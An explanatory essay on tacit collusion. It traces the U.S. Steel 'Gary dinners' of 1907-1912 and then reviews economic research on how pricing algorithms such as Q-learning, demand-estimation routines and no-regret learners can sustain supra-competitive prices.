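Gary said that honour kept the pledges in force. At the dinner of January 1911 he told the producers that they had something better than a contract with a penalty attached. They had become friends and neighbours, and a man whose honour was at stake was in a position "more binding on him than any written or verbal contract". The guests applauded. Farquhar MacRae, an accountant, examined U.S. Steel's books for the House committee. *Startling Exposure*, a newspaper article of February 1912, quotes his report, which assumes that the diners' word was "ample security" for their cooperation.

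There is reason to discount some of this, because the executives thought that promises were illegal but moral obligations were not, so they would have described whatever bound them as moral. But several did more than repeat Gary's phrases, and their answers show that the obligation was narrower than he made it sound. John Topping, the president of Republic Steel, told his rivals about his price cut in May 1911 at a meeting of their trade institute. He testified that he did so out of moral obligation and courtesy, and that he would have expected the same from some of them but not all.

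A producer could therefore cut his price without breaking his word, as long as he told the others. This pledge is much easier to keep than a pledge never to cut, and it still protects the price because rivals can match an announced cut at once.

But honour doesn't bind people who don't care about it. According to American Heritage's *McKinley Era Mega Merger*, Andrew Carnegie sometimes joined pools and market-sharing agreements and dropped out as soon as it suited him. The engineering firm Ford, Bacon & Davis joked, in Time's *Pittsburgh Minus*, that 60 percent of the people who make gentlemen's agreements are gentlemen, 30 percent only act like gentlemen and 10 percent do neither. Taken literally, those figures mean that a group of fifteen producers has a 79 percent chance of including at least one of the last kind, Jones's black sheep, and a group of six has a 47 percent chance.

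John Gates, who controlled both Republic and the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company, rejected cooperation. In testimony quoted by the House Committee on Investigation of United States Steel Corporation (1912), he said he would rather run his mills full in an open market than at 40, 50 or 60 percent of capacity in a "fictitious" one. Yet in June 1907, five months before the first dinner, his Tennessee company was asking $30 a ton for standard rails, $2 above the usual industry price. It had already sold most of its output well ahead. A producer with all the orders he could fill had no reason to undercut his rivals, even if he felt no duty to them.

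### Price wars, and the company that could start one

Charles Schwab, a former president of U.S. Steel who later ran a competitor, told a tariff hearing in 1908 that he would not lower his price for rails even to win an order for 100,000 tons. His stated reason was self-interest rather than honour: the mill next door would cut its own price in reply, and the "steel war" that followed would leave everyone without a profit. "Everybody by tacit and mutual understanding felt the same about that," he said.

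This fear would restrain large producers more than small ones. Suppose that a mill earns $12 above running costs on each ton of rails at a price of $28, and that a small secret discount would win it an extra order for 20,000 tons. It gains nearly $240,000. If the other mills find out, the price might fall as it did when the rail pool broke up in 1897, which Jones puts at a drop from $28 to $16.50. A mill that normally sells 500,000 tons a year would lose its $240,000 gain in about two weeks at the lower price. One that sells 50,000 tons would take about five months. The profit margin and tonnages are invented, but the pattern matches the testimony. Benner said that the larger companies kept to their announced prices, and Gary complained that many small ones kept their mills full "regardless of the price".

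Fear of a price war explains why producers would stay at $28, but not how they arrived at that price. U.S. Steel's executive committee adopted it at its first meeting, when the rail pool still existed, and it lasted for about fifteen years. One executive testified that he never discussed the price with his rivals, but by then it was already established, so he had no need to.

For the other products, the clearest evidence of a threat comes from February 1909. Gary told the producers that U.S. Steel was the only company really selling at its advertised prices, and that it would stop sharing information about its business and "go alone". The company's president then told an important subsidiary that it could meet any competing offer. U.S. Steel won most of the new orders during the open market. According to a March report to the Carnegie subsidiary's board, the other mills seemed to find the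 pace "a little too fast for them".

Eight months after Gary's announcement, the producers held a dinner in his honour and gave him a loving cup. King said that Gary had given them good advice, "which has made us a great deal of money". The government's lawyer later told the Supreme Court that U.S. Steel had given its rivals a taste of competition so that they would not stray so far again. Gary denied that he carried a "big stick". He may just have been tired of losing orders, but his motive made little difference to the smaller mills. The punishment in the two-seller model at the start is also just a return to competition.

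Lamoreaux argues that this threat made the dinners more effective than the formal pools had been. The Supreme Court reasoned in 1920 that a company that needed such meetings could not have controlled prices alone. Page replies that even a dominant company gains by persuading smaller ones to hold their prices and limit their expansion. These views are compatible if U.S. Steel could lower prices at will but needed help to keep them up, which is roughly what happened in 1908 and 1909.

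Holding prices up hurt U.S. Steel too. Smaller mills could sell a little below its list prices and grow, and by 1911 its competitors made more than half of the country's finished rolled steel. Gary deliberately accepted some loss of market share because he wanted to placate both his rivals and the antitrust authorities. He told his biographer that he aimed for about half of most markets.

### What the meetings added

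Regular contact made cheating easier to notice. Witnesses said they expected rivals to discover any departure from an announced price and to raise it at a later meeting. Contact also protected producers from buyers who lied about rival offers. A buyer could tell one mill that another had offered a dollar less, and a mill that could not check might cut its price to match an offer that did not exist. Its rivals would then see a real price cut and might respond to it. Gary reminded the producers in May 1911 that cooperation had allowed them to defeat such buyers.

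The meetings also let the producers lower their prices without starting a price war, which the beam pool of 1896 had failed to do. Producers who kept to a price out of honour or fear still needed someone to name the new one. When price cutting spread in mid-1908, the large steel companies met and agreed that prices needed "readjustment", and Gary announced the amounts. Similarly, after Republic cut its prices in 1911, U.S. Steel published a new list and said it expected others to follow.

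Information alone was not enough to keep the pledges in force. Gary knew during 1908 that smaller mills were undercutting U.S. Steel, but the undercutting continued. It is hard to say how much the exchange of information contributed, because in February 1909 he withdrew both U.S. Steel's information and its restraint on prices at once. Both returned that autumn. The loss of either one could have caused the fall in prices between those dates, and no other episode in the record separates their effects.

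### Retaliation without a penalty clause

MacRae did not think the lack of a penalty made the dinners harmless. He pointed out that antitrust law would have stopped the producers from enforcing a penalty, so they would not have had one even if they were serious about their pledges. The majority of the House committee agreed that the dinners had fixed prices and limited output as effectively as the discarded pools. A minority of the committee thought the question "somewhat difficult and delicate" and wanted a more careful study of what the diners had done.

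These agreements had no formal enforcement, so a producer who cut his price forfeited no bond and paid no fine. But he would probably have to explain himself at the next meeting, and if enough producers cut their prices, U.S. Steel could end the high price for everyone.

An open market was a clumsy punishment because, unlike a fine, it also hurt the companies that had kept the rules. This may be why U.S. Steel put up with undercutting for more than half a year before it acted. A small mill could reasonably expect to get away with a few discounts, and many evidently did.

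The understandings of the 1890s probably had even less to keep them in force. Any producer could start a price war then too, but no company had U.S. Steel's market power across the whole range of products. Carnegie's company came closest, but Carnegie was usually ready to leave agreements, whereas Gary used U.S. Steel's size to hold them together.

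## How do separately trained algorithms learn to keep prices high?

Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without predicting how rivals would respond to a price cut, as a steel producer could when he kept to his announced price. In the best-known demonstration, two programs each kept a table of how profitable every price had been in every situation, and gradually came to choose the prices with the best record. Most pairs settled on prices far above the competitive level. When the experimenters made one program undercut the other, the other cut its price too.

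The method is Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that many firms set prices with it. Economists study it because it has only a few settings, each with a clear economic meaning, and because more advanced learning software works on the same principle.

### A table that learns from profits

A Q-learning program chooses from a fixed list of prices. It keeps a table with one row for each state and one column for each price. In the standard experiment, the state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 such pairs, so the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted profit from charging price a in state s and then always charging the price that looks best.

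Each period the program finds the row for the current state and usually charges the price with the highest entry. It then observes its profit π and its rival's price. The two new prices form the next state, s′, and the program revises the one entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how much weight the newest result gets. The last term, the best entry in the next state's row, stands in for all later profit.

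In the simulated market described earlier, the unit cost is 1, the competitive price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price is about 1.925. Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78 and each has been earning 0.3223 a period. With δ = 0.95, earning that for ever is worth 0.3223/0.05, or about 6.45. If the entry for cutting to 1.62 is 6.50, undercutting looks slightly better than staying at 1.78.

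The program tries 1.62 and earns 0.354, about 10 percent more than before. But suppose the best entry in the next row is only 6.20, because the rival's price was usually low after earlier cuts like this one. With α = 0.15, the new entry is

$$0.85 \times 6.50 + 0.15 \times (0.354 + 0.95 \times 6.20) \approx 6.46.$$

After a second such experience, the entry falls to 6.43, below 6.45. From then on, the program stays at 1.78 in this state. (The table entries are invented, but the profits follow from the market's demand formula.) The table contains no model of the rival and no record of an agreement. The rival's reaction affects the table only through the low profits that came after a price cut.

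The program would never learn any of this if it always charged the price that currently looked best, so it also has to explore by choosing some prices at random. All its choices are random at first, and the random share then declines as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far. At β = 0.000004, a typical setting, the program chooses at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and less than 2 percent after a million.

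A program cannot learn to coordinate with a rival that prices at random. Frick points out that such a rival cannot punish anybody, so the best reply to it is never collusive. High prices can emerge only once the programs have cut back on random exploration enough for each one's price to depend on what the other charged. By then, each program is learning about a rival whose behaviour is still changing. Mathematicians have proved that a single Q-learning program in a stable environment finds the best policy, but the proof does not cover two programs learning at once, so economists study that case with simulations.

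### The experiment of 2020

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two such programs in this market. Each program had 15 prices to choose from, between 1.43 and 1.97, a memory of one period and a discount factor of 0.95. They ran each session until neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each.

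The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent for every combination, on a scale where 0 percent is competition and 100 percent is monopoly. It was 85 percent for the combination studied most closely. In 28 percent of the sessions with that combination, both programs charged the same constant price. In 37 percent, each held a different constant price, and in the rest their prices cycled, mostly over two periods.

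More sellers reduced the gain, but by less than one might expect.

| Sellers | Entries in each table | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 85% |
| 3 | about 50,000 | 64% |
| 4 | over 750,000 | 56% |

Part of the decline occurs because larger tables need more exploration to fill. When Calvano and colleagues allowed three sellers more exploration, the gain rose to nearly 75 percent. In early laboratory experiments, groups of three people rarely colluded tacitly and groups of four almost never did, though some later groups did about as well as the programs.

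Two variations suggest that the high prices depend on memory and patience, as theory requires. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot react to an undercutter, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. Less patient programs also earned less. In this market, the threat of a permanent price war can sustain the monopoly price only if the discount factor is above roughly 0.4. At 0.35, the gain fell to 16 percent, and up to 12 points of that can arise merely because the list of prices doesn't include the exact competitive one.

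### The forced price cut

A high price might simply mean that the programs never discovered undercutting. To test this, Calvano and colleagues took trained pairs of programs and forced one program in each pair to undercut the other for a single period. They then let both follow their own tables again.

When both programs had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the rival responded by cutting its own by about 13 percent, to 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. The first program also charged a low price in that period, on average just above its rival's. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

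A program that remembers only one period can carry out a punishment lasting several, because the last period's prices show how far the punishment has gone. If both sellers charged about 1.54 last period, the row for that state gives a somewhat higher price, the row for the resulting state gives a higher price still, and so on until the price is back at 1.78.

This fits the definition of punishment given earlier, and Calvano and colleagues offer two further reasons to read it as punishment. First, after a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period before raising them again. A system that was only drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first. Second, across their settings, harsher responses went with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

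None of this requires communication or intention. Each program receives only the last prices and its own profit. The programmers did not write a rule for retaliation, and the program cuts its price because a low price has the highest entry in the table row for the last prices. Charles Schwab could foresee a "steel war" without starting one, whereas a Q-learning program has to undercut repeatedly to learn that it loses money by doing so.

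Similar results appear when sellers take turns setting prices. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learning programs sell identical goods this way, each responding only to the rival's current price. With few prices to choose from, they often settled on a high price that neither could gain by changing. With more prices, they increasingly fell into a cycle, undercutting each other step by step until one raised its price sharply and the undercutting resumed. Average prices were still above the competitive level. Petrol prices often follow the same cycle.

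### Training that takes a century

At a moderate level of exploration, the 2020 programs took about 850,000 periods to settle. If a period is an hour, that is 97 years. If it is a minute, that is about 19 months, but few sellers can tell within a minute how customers have responded to a new price.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) consider this a serious defect. The final version of their paper, *Artificial Collusion*, concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive outcomes only on timescales irrelevant to what the firm is trying to maximise. A firm that discounted profit by a factor of 0.95 per period would not care what happened after 850,000 periods, though, as noted earlier, such settings are a poor guide to real firms' patience.

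Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising long before training is complete, and that firms could train their programs in simulations, where a session takes seconds. But what a program learns with one partner transfers badly to another. When the researchers paired programs from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. The programs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that would still take years if they set one price an hour.

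Frick's 2026 study tests whether better software learns faster. It uses soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network estimates how profitable each price is and another sets the price. Each observation also adjusts the estimates for similar prices, and the program explores more where its estimates are poor. After 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly prices, 36 percent of the one-period undercuts that Frick tested were unprofitable. In those cases, the rival retaliated for one period and prices then gradually recovered.

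This is much faster, but the coordination is much weaker. The average profit gain was about 30 percent, less than the 40 percent that sellers in this market would achieve by setting prices at random. The 36 percent is also hard to interpret by itself, because 41 percent of the undercuts were already unprofitable after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level and undercutting could gain little. Frick's stronger evidence is the pattern of retaliation and recovery in the successful runs.

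When undercutting was profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent. In one run that Frick mapped in detail, prices recovered after a small cut but settled near the competitive level after a large one.

### Identical programs in a tidy market

The published version of *Artificial Collusion* raises another problem. The competing firms in these simulations use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start the algorithm at the same moment. Real firms would probably need an explicit agreement to match all of this, in which case their coordination would not be tacit.

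Calvano and colleagues varied the sellers' costs but kept their software alike. When one seller's unit cost was half the other's, the profit gain fell only to 76 percent, and when it was a quarter, the gain fell to 71 percent. Lee (2026) found in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that mixing different language models in a market did not by itself reduce collusion.

Timing seems to matter more. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* lets two Q-learning programs revise their prices at random moments and varies how often those moments coincide. Programs that could see the rival's current price kept colluding even when they rarely moved together, but those that saw only the rival's average price since their own last move colluded only if they updated nearly in step. So assuming simultaneous pricing makes little difference in markets where prices are public, but it does matter where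 a seller has only a rough idea of what the other has been charging.

Real markets also change in ways the basic simulation leaves out. In tests by Calvano and colleagues, random swings in demand reduced the profit gain to between 70 and 80 percent. When a second or third seller entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60 percent, punishments became mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. The nail and billet pools had similar trouble with newcomers, although the simulated entrant arrives by chance and is not attracted by the high price.

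Evidence conflicts on whether algorithms still keep prices high when they have more prices to choose from. With 100 possible prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated this with training fixed at two million periods, and the longer list lowered prices from 64 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 24 percent. If both sellers charged those average prices, their profit gains would be about 84 and 37 percent. Calvano and colleagues let their programs run until they settled, so the difference may partly reflect unfinished training. A real seller who can charge any whole number of cents has many prices to choose from and limited time to train a program.

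Calvano and colleagues also acknowledge that they changed one feature of the market at a time. They did not include lasting cost changes that affect only one firm. If a market had such changes, a rival's price cut might reflect cheaper supplies rather than an attempt to take customers, and a program that punished it would start a pointless price war.

Even if the programs coordinate, a firm might do better with a different one. *Artificial Collusion* reports that the first alternative pricing rule tested outperformed Q-learning. A firm has little reason to keep software that a competitor can beat so easily. Frick replies that, by the same paper's analysis, choosing a learning algorithm can still make sense if the firm is patient or the algorithm learns fast enough. Q-learning is too slow to meet the speed condition, and Frick's faster algorithm only partly meets it.

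### Punishment or unfinished learning?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the forced price cut. Den Boer and colleagues show that strategies with no collusive logic can produce the same fall and recovery in prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined 1,024 trained pairs with learning switched off. Before running other tests, they reproduced the original pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and a one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92 percent of them.

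When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. No steel producer would have started a price war because a competitor charged too much. The result makes the programs' price cuts look less like a reaction to cheating, but the researchers accept that it doesn't settle the matter, because in theory a punishment strategy may respond to any departure from the usual price.

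Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that in 914 of the pairs, prices returned to the same place from every possible starting point. Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same result in 92 percent of their sessions and interpreted it as a reliable way to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the recovery proves little, because it would follow any disturbance. They seem to be right about the recovery, but undercutting is costly because of the low prices before prices recover, and those occur under either interpretation.

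A more damaging result comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who held one program's table fixed and calculated the best possible sequence of prices against it. On average, that sequence earned 17.5 percent more than the other program's learned behaviour. In five pairs trained until they settled, as in the original experiment, the gain was 10.4 percent. The retaliation therefore deters a competitor that undercuts once and then returns to the old price, but not one that can plan around it.

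This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions each program was playing its best response to the other, and that the average loss was only 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found just one such pair in 1,024. They think the earlier check covered only one-step improvements, but Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's whole strategy. The shorter training explains some of the gap but evidently not all of it. Frick's tests don't settle the question because they cover only undercuts lasting one or five periods.

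In simpler settings, some algorithms learn to punish defection, while others reach high prices without learning to punish. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at a high price when they stop experimenting, without having learned that undercutting would be profitable. The paper calls this "spurious" collusion, meaning high prices that no punishment supports. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites a proof that Q-learning programs with a one-period memory learn a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting but both are worse off if both defect. Each program repeats its last move if that move did well and switches if it did badly, so one defection leads to a round of mutual defection and then to renewed cooperation. A program that trained against copies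 of itself for the experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also learned to punish each deviation for exactly one period.

Algorithms can therefore learn to punish price cuts, and in small games this punishment is easy to recognise. In the 15-price market, the algorithms retaliate, which makes the obvious way of undercutting unprofitable. But much of their success in keeping prices high depends on facing a partner that has stopped experimenting and does not search for a better strategy. A firm with more capable software might well find one.

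### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024) studied its effect on margins. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly in ways that suggest automation. Most of these changes happened around the time the software spread.

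A station may buy software when its local market is changing, so comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect. The study therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, since those decisions are less likely to depend on one station's local market.

In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated the following changes in margins.

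| Market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Stations with local competitors | up 9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | no change |
| Two stations, both adopt | up 28% |

Stations without competitors did not raise their margins. If the software only predicted demand better, they should have benefited too, as should stations that adopted it when their competitors did not. Weaker competition is therefore the most natural explanation. The increases also came gradually, over a couple of years, as one would expect if the programs were learning.

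But that is much faster than any of the simulations. Stations changed their prices about once an hour, so two years is roughly 17,500 periods, compared with Frick's 50,000 and the 850,000 of the original experiment. The stations' software may have learned more efficiently, or it may not have started from nothing. There may also be other causes, such as station managers slowly becoming comfortable with higher recommended prices, or two stations pricing alike because they have the same supplier. The study treats the software as a black box, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* notes that existing field data in general do not isolate which features of the algorithms or the markets produced the higher prices.

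No one has reported forcing a price cut in a real market either, to see how a rival's program responds. The petrol study shows that margins rose where both competing stations automated their pricing, but not that either station's program would have punished the other for cutting its price.

### Repricing software on Amazon

Automated pricing is also common on Amazon. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items by Chen, Mislove and Wilson, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Klein adds that the automated sellers tended to charge more and sell more, but that the study does not establish whether the software was the cause. According to Lee, later work by Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion.

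Most pricing software probably doesn't learn. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports that online sellers use simple if-then rules far more often than reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. A typical rule specifies what the program does when the seller holds Amazon's "Buy Box", the offer shown most prominently, and what it does when a competitor holds it.

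Hillenbrand and colleagues asked people to write such rules in a laboratory market with prices from 2 to 10, in which the cheaper seller won each sale. Suppose both sellers start at 10. If each keeps its price after winning and matches its competitor's price after losing, the price stays at 10. If each instead undercuts by 1 after losing, the price falls to 2. Matching also punishes price cuts, since a seller who cuts to 9 soon faces a competitor at 9.

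In the experiment, most of the features the researchers borrowed from commercial software, such as warnings about price wars, raised prices. Average prices were highest when the software offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, which copies the competitor's last move. People chose these rules from a menu before the market opened and could not change them during a round, so the programs did not learn to retaliate.

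## Can algorithms raise prices without any threat of punishment?

Pricing programs can settle on high prices even if none ever retaliates against a price cut. In some cases, a statistical mistake leads each seller to underestimate how many customers a higher price will drive away. In at least one case, neither seller makes a mistake, and neither could earn noticeably more by changing its program.

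### A rival's price hidden in the sales figures

Many firms set prices by fitting a line to their own past prices and sales, charging the price that would earn the most if the line were right, and repeating this as new data arrive. The line leaves out competitors' prices, perhaps because firms can't see them or because the simpler model is easier to run.

Suppose two sellers have no production costs, and the first one's sales are

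$$q_1 = 100 - 10p_1 + 5p_2,$$

with the same formula the other way round for the second. The competitive price is $6.67 and the monopoly price is $10. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, use this market, in smaller units, to study the routine.

If both sellers charge $8 one month and $9 the next, each sells 60 units and then 55. A seller that looks only at its own figures concludes that a $1 increase reduces its sales by 5 units. It fits the line q = 100 − 5p and charges $10, the monopoly price. But its sales fell by only 5 units because the rival also raised its price. If the rival's price had stayed the same, a $1 increase would have reduced them by 10. For example, if the rival had charged $8.50 in both months, the seller would have sold 62.5 and 52.5 units, found the correct slope and charged about $7.13.

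Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Its size depends on r, the average change in the rival's price when the seller's own price rises by $1. The fitted line has a slope of −10 + 5r, and two identical sellers stop changing their prices once both charge $100/(15 − 5r).

| Rival's average move per $1 | Sales the seller expects to lose per $1 | Price where both stop |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | $6.67 |
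| $0.50 | 7.5 | $8.00 |
| $1 | 5 | $10.00 |

At $10, each seller earns $500. A seller that knew the true demand could cut its price to $7.50, sell 75 units and earn $562.50, an eighth more. The routine doesn't find this better price because, once both prices have settled, the sales figures contain no new information about what would happen if only one seller cut its price.

### Why independent sellers' prices start to move together

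Earlier studies of this routine found high prices only when an outside factor linked the sellers, such as experiments that were already correlated. Baek and colleagues show that sellers who experiment independently can create this link themselves.

In the model, each seller first charges random prices around some average and then switches to the routine. Suppose both experimented around $5. Because they experimented independently, each seller's first fitted line has the right slope, and each raises its price to $6.25. Since both prices rose together, each seller's records show a price increase that lost few customers. The fitted line therefore becomes flatter and the next price is higher, which adds another joint increase to the data. Prices pass the competitive level and, if the initial experiments were small, end up near $10.

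Sellers that experimented around $8.50 first cut their prices to $7.13 together. Each gains fewer customers than it would by cutting alone, so their estimated demand lines flatten too. Their prices then climb back to about $8.50 and stay there. So sellers that start below the competitive price can end up charging more than sellers that start above it.

The main theorem covers any number of identical sellers with straight-line demand. Long-run prices exceed the competitive level if the sellers' average experimental prices are either all above or all below their best replies to the others' average. Averages of $7.50 and $8.50 meet this condition because both are above the best replies, which are $7.13 and $6.88. Averages of $7 and $9 don't, because $7 is below the best reply to $9, which is $7.25, while $9 is above the best reply to $7. The condition is not necessary, and prices also rose in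 some simulations that didn't meet it. Larger experiments weaken the effect because they give each seller more data in which its own price changed and its rival's didn't.

Near the boundary, the outcome depends partly on chance. When both sellers experimented around $6.60, just below the competitive price, about a quarter of 2,500 simulated runs stayed near that price and the rest ended close to the monopoly price.

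Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 rental homes in central Boston, with a more realistic model of demand. After 50 periods of experiments and 450 of the routine, most rents were above the competitive level unless the experiments were centred close to it. Most of the increase came within the first 50 periods of the routine, far sooner than Q-learning programs settle. But the simulation treats every home as a separate firm and assumes that Boston's observed rents were competitive, so it can't show whether real landlords were already charging more than the competitive level.

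### Price experiments that fall into step

Programs can make a similar mistake without fitting a demand line. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied a program that records the average profit from each price and adds a bonus that is larger for prices it has seldom tried. It then charges the price with the highest total. It ignores the competitor's price and treats that price's effect on profit as noise. A monopolist using this method will eventually find its best price.

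Suppose two sellers in the market above use it, can charge only $6.67 or $10, and face no random changes in demand. Their profits per period are as follows.

| | Rival charges $6.67 | Rival charges $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges $6.67 | $444 | $556 |
| Seller charges $10 | $333 | $500 |

The lower price earns more whatever the rival does. In the first two periods, each program tries each price once. If they try them in the same order, both record $444 for the low price and $500 for the high one. If they try them in opposite orders, both record $556 for the low price and $333 for the high one.

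Either way, the two programs have identical records. The method makes no random choices once a program's record differs between the two prices, so from the third period on both programs always charge the same price, either $6.67 or $10. Any early earnings of $556 and $333 count for less and less in the averages, which approach $444 for the low price and $500 for the high one. Hansen and colleagues prove that the share of periods at the low price falls towards zero.

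Random demand can stop the programs from changing prices in sync. In simulations with 91 possible prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80, the outcome depended on how noisy each period's profit was.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Pairs with prices less than a cent apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% |

At the lowest noise level, each program earned only 81 percent of what it could have earned against the same rival prices if it had known demand. A better-informed rival would therefore undercut it.

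A little randomness in the programs also removes the effect. When Hansen and colleagues had each program pick a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise charge the price with the best record, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds more generally that identical sellers using programs of this kind always end up with high prices if their method has no random element, and never do in the long run under a broad class of randomised methods. Fuller information can also prevent high prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison in which programs that received feedback on every possible price reached competitive prices, while those that learned only from the price they had charged did not.

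Hansen and colleagues looked for the pattern in Amazon prices for 830 products. The correlation between the top two sellers' prices tended to be near zero or near one. Products with the steadiest demand, judging by how regularly new reviews appeared, had more closely correlated prices, and their top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers. The theory predicts this, but the researchers could not see the sellers' software or costs. Steady demand also makes secret price cuts easier to notice, so ordinary tacit collusion might produce the same pattern.

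### What happens if sellers keep experimenting

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) compares "oblivious" sellers, who ignore competitors' prices when estimating demand, with "informed" sellers, who account for them. Both add random variation to their prices.

If oblivious sellers let this variation fade, their prices can settle near the competitive level, near the monopoly level or in between, depending on chance. If they keep it at a constant size, prices converge to the competitive level. Wu and Zeevi prove this under fairly strict conditions, and in their simulations it also happened when those conditions were far from met. This doesn't contradict Baek and colleagues, whose sellers experiment only at the start.

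A seller can keep experimenting with its price at little cost. By Wu and Zeevi's formula, random price variation with a standard deviation of 50 cents would cost a seller in the example market about $2.50 a period, out of a competitive profit of $444.

High prices in their simulations also depended on the sellers experimenting at similar rates. When one seller experimented much more than its rival, it learned how customers really responded, and prices clustered around the competitive level. Wu and Zeevi expect each seller to experiment more to avoid knowing less than its rival, until the high prices disappear. Informed sellers do even better than those that experiment, because they earn competitive profits without the permanent cost of experimenting. They also earn more than oblivious competitors in the same market.

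Sellers might not start this race, because two oblivious sellers that both experiment little can earn more than two informed ones, which end up with only competitive profits. Wu and Zeevi's comparison of the two approaches excludes this case by assuming that oblivious sellers keep experimenting. They also judge a seller mainly by how much more it could have earned against its rivals' actual prices. A seller earning nearly $500 might prefer not to disturb the market if it expects its rival to learn as well. Hansen and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that firms may jointly gain from being "willfully misspecified".

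### Random prices against a good learner

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues describe high prices that don't depend on either seller misreading the market. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much on average as any single fixed price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. This seller observes those prices and can calculate what each alternative would have earned. The other seller draws its price every period from a fixed distribution and never reacts to anything.

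Suppose a buyer will pay up to $1, production costs nothing and the cheaper seller makes the sale. The competitive price is about zero. If the second seller picks any price between zero and $1 with equal probability, a learning algorithm that charges p dollars makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Its best price is 50 cents, which earns it an average of 25 cents. The random seller makes the sale half the time, at an average price of 25 cents, so it earns 12.5 cents on average. The buyer pays 37.5 cents on average.

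The random seller can do better by choosing high prices more often. Suppose the probability that its price exceeds p is 0.368/p, for any p between $0.368 and $1. The learner then earns 36.8 cents on average at any price in that range. If the random seller chooses prices near $1 slightly more often than this, the learner will prefer a price close to $1. The random seller undercuts that price about 63 percent of the time and also earns about 36.8 cents on average, so the buyer pays about 74 cents on average. This simplified calculation agrees with the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues for markets with up to 200 possible prices. They prove that prices will be well above zero, but not that they will be this high.

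Undercutting doesn't help either seller. The learner is already making its best reply to the random prices. If the random seller shifted to lower prices, the learner would adapt and the market price would fall. The proof that neither seller can gain appreciably requires a stricter kind of learner, with no "swap regret". Such a learner could not have earned appreciably more by, for example, charging 40 cents every time it charged 50. Against it, the random seller can't earn appreciably more in the long run than it would by drawing its prices from the best fixed distribution.

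The high price therefore persists when only one seller learns well. If both use no-swap-regret algorithms, prices become competitive. In the simple market where the cheaper seller makes every sale, several common no-regret methods also lead to competitive prices when both sellers use them.

It is debatable whether this arrangement is free of threats. When the rival cuts its prices, the learner follows, which gives the rival a reason to keep prices high, much as fear of a "steel war" gave Charles Schwab one. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues claim only that neither program explicitly encodes a threat. The learner cuts its price because that is profitable at the time. Their paper is purely theoretical and offers no evidence that real firms randomise their prices in this way.

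### Is it collusion?

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) begins with two merchants who meet in a tavern to discuss fixing prices but decide not to risk it because it is illegal. The sellers in these models never meet, and economists disagree about whether they collude.

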